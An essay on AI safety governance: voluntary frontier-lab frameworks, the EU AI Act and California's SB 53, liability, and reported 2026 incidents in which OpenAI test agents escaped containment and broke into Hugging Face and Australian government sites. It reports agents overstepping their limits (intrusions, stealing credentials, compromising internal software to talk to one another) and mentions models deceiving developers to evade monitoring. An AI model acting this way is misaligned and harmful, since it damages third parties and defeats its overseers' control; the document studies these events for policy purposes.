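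With these speeds, the trap exists only when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Below that range, both teams do better by racing, and above it, teams generally learn to be safe without any help. Han and colleagues argue that a regulator who punished every unsafe team would hold back useful innovation when the risk is low, and that early on nobody knows how high the risk is.

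Han and colleagues therefore let teams make a pledge before the race. It takes effect only if both teams agree, and only a team that breaks it faces punishment. They then simulate a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whichever strategies earn most. Across much of the intermediate-risk range, the most successful teams offer to pledge, keep their word if the other team agrees, and punish teams that break the pledge. If the other team refuses, they skip precautions too, so a team can't gain an advantage by refusing. At low risk, most teams decline to pledge and instead race freely.

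Punishment in the model slows both the cheat and the team that punishes it. In one version, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, which leaves the punisher faster. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. An outside institution can punish cheats instead, with similar results, though smaller penalties are less effective.

Few of these conditions hold for the Seoul commitments. A team in the model can see that its rival has cheated, but even METR, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, was unsure how fast the company was moving. Companies also have no obvious way to slow a rival that breaks its commitments. Six signatories published no framework, and the commitments gave nobody the power to punish them. Han and colleagues suggest damage to reputation as one possible punishment. Public criticism does some of that damage, but it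 didn't stop xAI from weakening its framework. Laws in California and Europe now attach penalties to some of these duties.

Real companies can also rewrite their pledges partway through the race, which teams in the model can't do, and a company that lowers its threshold before crossing it hasn't technically cheated. Each race in the model has only two teams, while real developers compete with several others at once, some of which, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the commitments. The model's conditional pledge does resemble Anthropic's current policy, which contains commitments that apply only if competitors take comparable care. Without a reliable way to check on competitors, such commitments may never take effect.

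The model also leaves out harm to people outside the race; an unsafe winner can lose only its own gains. Han and colleagues find that racing is best for everyone when risk is low, but "everyone" means the two teams. If a disaster could also kill people who had no share in the prize, racing would stop being worthwhile for society at a much lower level of risk, even though the teams would have the same reasons to race.

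### Should a company be free to revise its promises?

Developers have a reasonable case for changing their frameworks. They are planning for abilities that no model yet has, and some early thresholds were bound to be set at the wrong level. A company that could never correct them might waste effort on minor dangers and miss worse ones. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, adds that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

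Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the original idea with METR, defends Anthropic's change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He explains that one purpose of the original idea was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A policy can do that with ambitious goals as well as with a threat to stop. Anthropic says its public roadmap serves this purpose because it forces the company to find resources for work that may conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

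The critics' best reply is that outsiders need a promise for such conflicts, because nobody needs a company to promise what already suits it. If a company can withdraw its promise to pause because competitors might not pause, the public was less protected than it thought, since the company already had competitors when it made the promise. Stelling and colleagues also warn that, unless a company publishes its reasons for a change, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

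Anthropic explained its reasons at length, so on this point it kept to the Seoul commitments better than xAI or Google DeepMind, although it gave up more. But the Seoul text requires only that companies publish their reasons, and nobody has to accept them. New knowledge about how to test for a danger is a good reason to change a test. Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because stopping alone might not help, which could well be true. If it is, the people at risk need an arrangement that binds all the leading developers, which a framework one company writes for itself can't provide.

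## Laws that hold developers to their own safety plans in the European Union and California

The European Union and California now require leading AI developers to have safety frameworks, though each company still writes its own. European officials can judge whether a company's precautions are good enough, while California mainly requires a company to publish its framework, follow it and tell the truth about it.

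### The European duties and the optional code

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must document these models, give deployers the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. There are some exceptions for models that anyone can download.

The Act adds four duties for models that pose a "systemic risk". The developer must test them, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce the risks they create in Europe. It must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception.

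These duties are binding but very broad, so the European Commission had independent experts write a *Code of Practice* that explains how to meet them. It came out in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must write a framework and look for at least four dangers: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must define in advance how much risk it will accept, and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must also send the unredacted framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

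Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can use the Code to show that they meet those duties, while other companies must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The Commission has suggested that these companies compare their methods with the Code and explain any gaps, and has warned that they may receive more requests for information.

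About two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was on the initial list. Meta still has to comply with the Act, whereas a company that didn't sign the Seoul commitments had no obligations under them.

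During the first year the Commission had no power to fine these developers, and it promised to treat companies that had signed but not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. From 2 August 2026, the Act lets it demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, order a company to reduce a risk, and take a model off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply, which would probably take many months. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

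### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, in September 2025. It covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

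A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the dangers of using a model inside the company before release. It must then follow the framework. It can make changes, but must publish and justify any material ones within 30 days. A developer that changes its framework without a clear explanation, as xAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025, could now be penalized.

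With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

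The framework only has to cover "catastrophic" risks. SB 53 defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The law mostly protects third parties, but only when many of them are at risk. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to plan for the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which a person with guns killed eight people.

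### Staff who report danger, and the penalties

A regulator that rarely inspects a company depends on its employees to report problems. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share these reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except with any who are accused of wrongdoing.

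If an employee sues and shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. British workplace law also puts the burden of proof on the employer, who must show that it could not reasonably have done more. The new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

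Only California's attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the rules on frameworks, reports and honesty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, that is 0.005 percent of turnover. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million, which the Californian penalties could match only after 600 violations. SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents and not to mislead the public, but its penalty clause mentions only large ones.

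New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its terms came to resemble California's after negotiations with the legislature, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

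### One imagined attack under both laws

Suppose that in March 2027 an AI agent running on a large developer's model escapes its user's control. It breaks into the systems of a hospital in Lyon and another in Sacramento, and locks staff out of patients' records. The developer, which has signed the European Code, learns of this on 1 March. On 3 March a patient at each hospital dies because doctors can't check the patient's allergies, and the developer learns of both deaths that day.

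| What has happened | European Union, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California, to the Office of Emergency Services |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March: the hospitals lose their records | Probably a report by 6 March, as a serious cybersecurity breach; by 3 March if the attack has irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure | Probably no report, because nobody is hurt yet |
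| 3 March: two patients die | A report by 13 March | A report by 18 March; if more people are in imminent danger, a warning to the police or another suitable authority by 4 March |
| Afterwards | An update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | An amended report if the developer chooses |

The deadlines in the European column come from the Code. A developer that hadn't signed it would still have to follow the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay", which sets no number of days. Under the RAISE Act, the developer would probably have to tell New York by 6 March.

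The Californian law requires reporting later here because of how it defines a "critical safety incident". Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The 24-hour rule applies only to incidents that already meet this definition, so on 1 March the developer might know that patients were in danger and still not have to tell the state.

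NHTSA's crash reports have the same weakness, since they also leave out near misses. Legislators drew the definition narrowly because models misbehave constantly in tests, and officials could be overwhelmed by trivial reports. But breaking into a hospital is serious, and a report on the first day might have saved the patients.

SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell the hospitals anything either. Incident reports filed under the law are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only a yearly summary without names, from 2027. The Sacramento patient's family could still sue under ordinary law, because SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place. In Europe, new product liability rules that apply from 9 December 2026 treat software as a product, which should make it easier for the family in Lyon to claim compensation from the software's maker.

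### The first alleged breach

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. The accusation, which Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that had reached the "high" threshold for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI therefore needed special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

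OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", but said that the safety report released with the model had clarified it. According to that report, the safeguards were necessary only when a model had both high cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for a long time.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. That seems right, because a company that can decide what its plan means on the day it releases a model isn't much constrained by the plan. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but its text has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court that preferred the Midas Project's interpretation could therefore find that OpenAI broke the law, even if OpenAI had misread its framework honestly.

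The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The state's first big case against OpenAI came nine months later, but under two older and much broader laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after OpenAI's experimental agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and he sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

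The older laws carry smaller penalties on paper than SB 53. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. But it also wants court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. The older laws can also apply when no one has died.

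According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all of these incidents. Many of them may have fallen outside SB 53's definition of a critical incident, in which case the law would not have required OpenAI to report them. OpenAI said in a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab", and that it has engaged constructively with the state. No court has ruled on the allegations.

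### Do these laws reward vague plans?

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why a company might prefer to promise little. OpenAI was open to the accusation only because its framework specified which safeguards it would use and when. A rival that had promised "appropriate protections" could have released the same model without giving critics a specific commitment to cite. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's requirements as "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

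Suppose a company is considering a promise to have outsiders test every model for four weeks before release. It sees a 10 percent chance that competition will one day make it want to skip the test, and breaking the promise would cost it $1 million. Writing the promise down therefore has an expected cost of $100,000, while a promise to test "as appropriate" costs nothing. Coglianese and Lazer found a similar problem in their model of planning rules, where a firm that must carry out its plan has less reason to plan well.

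A company can also keep its ambitious promises out of the legally binding document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The attorney general can punish the company for failing to follow the compliance framework. The Responsible Scaling Policy is harder to enforce, although the company is still barred from making misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

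Companies were weakening their frameworks before SB 53 existed, so the law can't be the main cause. Its supporters can also reply that a large developer isn't allowed to leave thresholds or safeguards out of its plan, because the law lists the subjects the plan must cover. The legislature noted in SB 53 that voluntary reporting had been inconsistent and insufficient. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic argued companies might have reason to put growth before safety and openness without the law. A duty that applies to every large developer makes it harder for one of them to gain an advantage by staying silent.

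This reply has some merit, but SB 53 only requires a company to describe its approach to each subject, so a company could describe a poor approach and still comply. In the case of the four-week test, the best defence of the law may be that its fines are too small to make a large company write a vague promise to avoid them. But fines that small also won't do much to make the company keep a precise promise.

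The European system is better protected against vague plans, because a company has to meet the duties in the Act whatever its plan says. If Meta wrote a framework full of "may" and "where appropriate", the Commission could still find that the company had failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk. But the Commission needs staff who can judge whether a precaution is good enough. American meat inspectors had a similar power over hazard plans but generally lacked the training to use it.

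Industry critics make the opposite complaint. A policy analyst writing for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" and has no clear standards. A company can indeed be fined when nobody has been hurt, but British inspectors could also act on the Science Museum's cooling towers without waiting for someone to be hurt. The problem with SB 53 is that officials may learn much less about the danger from the paperwork than the inspectors did from a water sample.

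Albergotti also reports that OpenAI warned lawmakers against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, California's environmental review law, has let opponents delay building projects for years with lawsuits. The comparison is weak, because private groups can sue under CEQA but only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's planning rules.

### Outside auditors whom nobody has to hire

Outside auditors with access to a company's records can check whether it follows its safety plan. An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, but legislators removed this duty before the bill passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists several other California AI bills that lost similar requirements during the legislative process. It suggests that lawmakers liked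 the idea of audits, but nobody had settled who was qualified to do them or what standards to apply. Business groups had made the same point, calling the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent".

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws meant to create that supply. The first (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. The second (CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) sets up a public register by 2029. After that, nobody may sell an audit of a company's compliance with state AI law without registering. Auditors can't take on an audit if they have a financial interest that would impair their judgment, or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit.

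SB 813 lets a company pay its auditor at market rates, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out paying directly for a favourable result, but a company can still choose a lenient auditor. BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for auditing organisations. The state agency could set them when it writes the criteria.

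The larger limitation of SB 813 is that it does not require developers to hire an auditor. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as "voluntary" and "flexible". A careful company might pay for an audit to impress customers or insurers, but one with something to hide would presumably go without, and the people it endangers have no way to make it get one.

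The Illinois legislature passed a bill in May 2026 that largely copies SB 53 but also requires large developers to commission an audit every year. The auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, and the company must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and by July the governor had signalled that he would sign it. In Congress, a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require audits twice a year by federally licensed organisations, and officials could refer the findings for prosecution.

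In a June 2026 essay that the committee quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aeroplanes. He asked for more than audits, calling for compulsory testing and for the government to be able to block or reverse a release. Neither SB 53 nor SB 813 gives California that power, but the European Commission has a version of it.

### Licensed private regulators

Auditors check whether a company follows rules that someone else wrote. The two proposals for private regulators would let private organisations write the rules as well.

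Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield describe the compulsory version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. The government would set a target, such as a limit on accidents, and companies would have to hire private regulators to work out how to meet it. The government would check whether each regulator's clients were meeting the target and discipline the regulators whose clients weren't. Clark and Hadfield stress that this isn't self-regulation, because elected governments would set the goals and answer for them.

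They also describe how similar arrangements have gone wrong. Credit-rating agencies failed to warn of the 2008 financial crisis, and American regulators relied on private parties before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They find more encouraging examples in the private bodies that certify medical devices and in Britain's approved regulators for lawyers.

Officials would soon notice if drones overseen by a private regulator kept crashing into people, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a regulator had halved the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. So a regulator could attract clients with low fees and light demands for years before anyone saw the consequences.

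Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* makes certification optional but sets a "heightened standard of care" for companies that join. Ball would apply the rules to the whole company rather than to particular models, because models change almost weekly and thresholds based on computing power soon go out of date. In return, a company would gain legal protection covering harm that its customers cause by misusing its models.

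Ball argues that lawsuits are a poor way to govern AI during a rapid transition, and the protection gives companies a reason to join. Protected companies could still face claims under consumer protection and civil rights law. The protection concerns misuse by customers, so it also seems unlikely to cover an agent that attacks someone when no customer has asked it to.

Third parties would lose the most from this bargain, and they would have no part in the decision to join. Suppose a customer uses a chatbot to write malicious software that costs a hospital $10 million. The hospital has no contract with the developer, and the customer probably can't pay. If the developer had a certificate, the hospital could sue only the customer, even if it could show that the developer had been careless. The Tumbler Ridge families' claims also depend on a user's conduct, so a scheme like this might have stopped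 many of them if OpenAI had held a certificate.

Certification could still leave outsiders better off if it prevented enough attacks, which depends on whether the private certifiers are strict. But protection from lawsuits removes one of the developer's reasons to be careful. It also removes a source of evidence, since a lawsuit can uncover internal records that no certifier has asked for. A fairer bargain might require certified companies to pay into a fund for people whom their customers injure.

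California's lawmakers considered a milder form of this protection and then dropped it. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, sponsored SB 813. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025), the May 2025 version would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The hospital could have sued, but it would probably have needed evidence from the developer's own files to overcome that presumption. In the version that Newsom signed, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The developer can show the audit to a jury, and the hospital can argue that the auditor missed something.

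This keeps existing rights to sue but adds no new ones. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers liable for some disasters causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. He then commissioned the expert report that led to SB 53. Stein and Harris (*California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, 2025) complain that the report contained no substantive discussion of liability. They think people should be able to sue AI companies whose products injure them, and warn that courts could take a decade or more to work out the rules case by case.

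## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents and who answers for harm to outsiders

Who pays for harm from AI became a more urgent question in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models were working as *agents*, meaning they used software on their own to pursue a goal over many steps. Hugging Face was a third party because it had neither asked for these agents nor used them.

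### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents moved through several internal systems over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its site. It still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. It reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to change their access tokens.

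Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to use a downloadable Chinese model instead.

Five days after that announcement, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop customers from hacking with them. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. They searched Hugging Face's database for the test answers. OpenAI's security team also noticed the activity, but by the time the two companies were in touch, Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and begun investigating it.

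OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face special access to its models to defend itself. It shut down the prototype and tightened its controls, which it said would slow its research. It found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and promised to notify the owners of any services affected. It listed no payment among its actions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

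Hugging Face then published a 23-page report, and Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI to publish more of its own account. OpenAI later disclosed earlier warnings in a technical report. In May, agents had used internal software in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised that software and caused an outage. OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe.

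OpenAI had a good reason to switch off safeguards that make a model refuse, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. That reason is weaker for running the model without a monitor that only alerts staff. Outsiders were therefore exposed to a more dangerous model than OpenAI's customers could use, with less protection around it. But disregard for outsiders doesn't fully explain the failure, because the agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems, and better containment would have protected both companies.

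### Australian government websites and other targets

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its earlier training and tests for other victims. It found that on 18 June an agent researching public spending on medicines had broken into a website that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the agent ran commands, copied internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

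The review also found agent activity on three other Australian government sites. Agents retrieved settings and logs from a crime statistics service in New South Wales, and settings and survey statistics from a health reporting system in Victoria. They tried and failed to get past access controls at a national health statistics agency, and apparently downloaded only public material there.

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 11 August and reported it on 10 September, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The Australian government therefore learned of it 84 days after it happened and 30 days after OpenAI did. OpenAI sent its report to a public mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws. By then it had known for weeks how seriously outsiders took such incidents. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke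 from Albanese* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken too long and warned of legal consequences. On 29 September OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have told the government sooner, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026).

In another case, an attack in May involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a public library of code, to stop accepting new users. Independent researchers, not OpenAI, later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained "oai", according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI said it was investigating. The law firm also cites reports of attempted hacks of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission,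 and of more than 16,500 scans aimed at the United Nations.

If OpenAI is right that every major AI lab has found this problem, there may be other victims who don't yet know what happened to them.

### Did any promise cover this?

OpenAI had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. In the White House commitments, it promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, including hacking. It was running such tests in July, but it had not promised to keep them from harming anyone.

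The Seoul commitments come closer, because OpenAI promised not to develop a model if it couldn't keep severe risks below a threshold, and that promise covers unreleased prototypes. But OpenAI chose its own threshold, and its 2025 safety framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-ins caused far less harm than that. They may still be evidence that OpenAI couldn't contain a model capable of much worse, which is the sort of risk the framework was supposed to manage.

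OpenAI had also told the White House that it would share information about dangers with governments. It did eventually tell Australia, and the promise had no deadline, so a breach is hard to prove. But a month's delay and an email to a general mailbox were a poor way to keep the promise. Neither set of commitments included a promise to notify or compensate the victims of an accident.

Reporting laws have gaps here too. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put models on the European market, so it is unclear whether it covers internal prototypes. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that regulators should interpret the Act according to its purpose, because otherwise similar incidents could go unreported. In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to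 Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that a company offers to others. The attack that prompted the bill began inside a structured test, so the bill might not have covered it.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups complained to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether AI companies keep their safety commitments. That seems true of the Australian breach, which the government learned of only because OpenAI reported it.

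### What a safeguard is worth to the firm

A hypothetical example shows why a company might go without a worthwhile safeguard. Suppose a developer has a 12 percent chance each year that agents will escape from a test, and better monitoring would cut that chance to 2 percent for $10 million a year. An escape would cost the developer $20 million, its customers $30 million and third parties $200 million. The monitoring would therefore prevent an expected loss of $25 million a year (10 percent of $250 million), but only $2 million of that loss would fall on the developer.

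If customers can make the developer bear their losses, by demanding refunds or taking their business elsewhere, but third parties can't sue, an escape costs the developer $50 million. Without monitoring, it expects to lose 12 percent of that, or $6 million a year. Monitoring would cost $10 million a year and reduce the expected loss to $1 million. The developer therefore expects to save $5 million a year by not monitoring, even though monitoring is worth two and a half times its cost when third parties' losses are counted.

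Under *negligence*, the developer must compensate third parties only if it was careless. Judge Learned Hand gave American courts a well-known test in 1947. A person who leaves out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. Here B is $10 million and the precaution would prevent $25 million of expected loss, so a developer without monitoring is careless. If it buys the monitoring, it owes third parties nothing for the escapes that still occur.

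Under *strict liability*, it pays for every escape, however careful it was.

| Rule | Expected yearly cost without monitoring | Expected yearly cost with monitoring | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability to third parties | $6 million | $11 million | Go without |
| Negligence, and every victim can prove its case | $30 million | $11 million | Buy it |
| Strict liability, and every victim can prove its case | $30 million | $15 million | Buy it |
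| Negligence, but victims recover only a tenth of their losses | $8.4 million | $11 million | Go without |
| Strict liability, but victims recover only half their losses | $18 million | $13 million | Buy it |

Negligence works as well as strict liability, as in the first three rows, only if victims can prove carelessness, which depends largely on records inside the company. Strict liability improves the developer's incentives here because victims have less to prove and so recover more often. If they recovered the same share under both rules, negligence would give the developer slightly more reason to buy the monitoring, because buying it would end the developer's liability.

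The two rules also differ in who pays for accidents that reasonable care doesn't prevent. Even with monitoring, third parties face an expected loss of $4 million a year (2 percent of $200 million). They bear that loss under negligence, but under strict liability the developer bears it, and so will cancel a set of tests that is worth only $3 million to it.

Neither rule works well when the damage is more than a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could cause a $500 billion disaster, and a $100 million safeguard would lower the chance of that by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard would prevent $500 million of expected harm. But the company can't lose more than $50 billion, so the safeguard would save it only $50 million. Because that is less than the safeguard costs, the company wouldn't buy it, even under strict liability.

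Compulsory insurance could close some of this gap, because an insurer that had to pay for the whole disaster would charge careless companies more. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that experts at a congressional event in October discussed copying the Price-Anderson Act, an American law that requires nuclear operators to buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. But the law also caps what operators owe, and an insurer would struggle to price a kind of disaster that has never happened.

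### What an outsider has to prove

An outsider who sues for negligence has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and caused a kind of loss that the law recognises. Hugging Face hasn't announced a lawsuit, but its experience shows how hard each of these could be to prove.

The duty of care may be the easiest element to establish. American courts generally expect people to take reasonable care when their own conduct puts others in physical danger. They are more reluctant to hold a company responsible for someone else's crime, a major difficulty for the families in Tumbler Ridge. By contrast, no user told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI set their task, ran them and chose their safeguards. But courts often recognise a narrower duty, or none, when the only harm is financial.

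To prove carelessness, Hugging Face could point to the warnings in May and early July and to the guardrails that OpenAI had but wasn't using. OpenAI could answer that the agents exploited a flaw nobody had known about, in a test environment it had isolated from the internet. It could also argue that other developers ran similar tests in the same way. That last argument might not be enough, because an American appeals court held in 1932 that a whole industry can be careless. The case concerned barges that sank in a storm while tugboats without working radios were towing them.

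Hugging Face knows all this only because OpenAI published it. A victim of a less open company would have to sue before demanding the company's records, and a court might dismiss the suit for lack of evidence before the victim could get them.

Tracing the cause can be harder still. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it had a log of more than 17,000 events but couldn't tell which model had attacked it. It thought the attacker might be using a downloadable model or someone else's chatbot. The Australian government apparently didn't know anyone had broken in. An outsider can't sue a developer it can't identify, and a developer that expects to stay unidentified has little to fear from either kind of liability.

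Several companies may also have contributed to the same harm. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* summarises a proposal by Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, to trace the human choices behind an AI system through five layers: its objective, its training, how a company deploys it, the user's instructions, and the care people take of it afterwards. OpenAI made the choices at all five layers in July, so responsibility was unusually concentrated. If a deployer had fine-tuned the model and a customer had given it a reckless instruction, the developer, deployer and customer could each have blamed the others. Speakers at the October event expected particular trouble with downloadable models that several people have modified.

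The last obstacle is that American courts often refuse compensation for carelessness that causes only financial loss, with no injury or property damage. Financial loss is the most likely result of a hack, but courts worry that compensating it could let one accident produce an endless chain of claims. Suppose an attack closes a site like Hugging Face for a day, and 1,000 small firms that rely on it lose $10,000 each. The site's owner might recover the cost of its repairs if a court treats damaged software as property, but the small firms would probably recover none of their $10 million.

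The federal law against hacking already lets some victims sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion. But Congress wrote it for people who break into computers intentionally, so a company whose agents broke in against its wishes has a strong defence.

### Published promises as evidence

A company's safety promise can help an outsider overcome some of these obstacles. Suppose a developer's framework says that staff will monitor every hacking test around the clock, and agents escape on a night when nobody is on duty. A victim can show the jury the framework as evidence that the company knew about the danger and considered constant monitoring practical. This evidence usually doesn't settle the case, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does. But the company would find it hard to argue that the precaution was unreasonable.

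The victim normally can't sue the company for breaking the promise itself, because the two have no contract. Public authorities have more legal options. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own policies. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official who spoke at the October event, thinks the federal ban on deceptive business practices could apply to companies using AI.

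If a company improves safety after an accident, federal rules generally stop the victim from using the changes as proof of carelessness, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. OpenAI's tighter controls since July would therefore do little to help Hugging Face in court. Guardrails that existed before the attack would be more useful as evidence.

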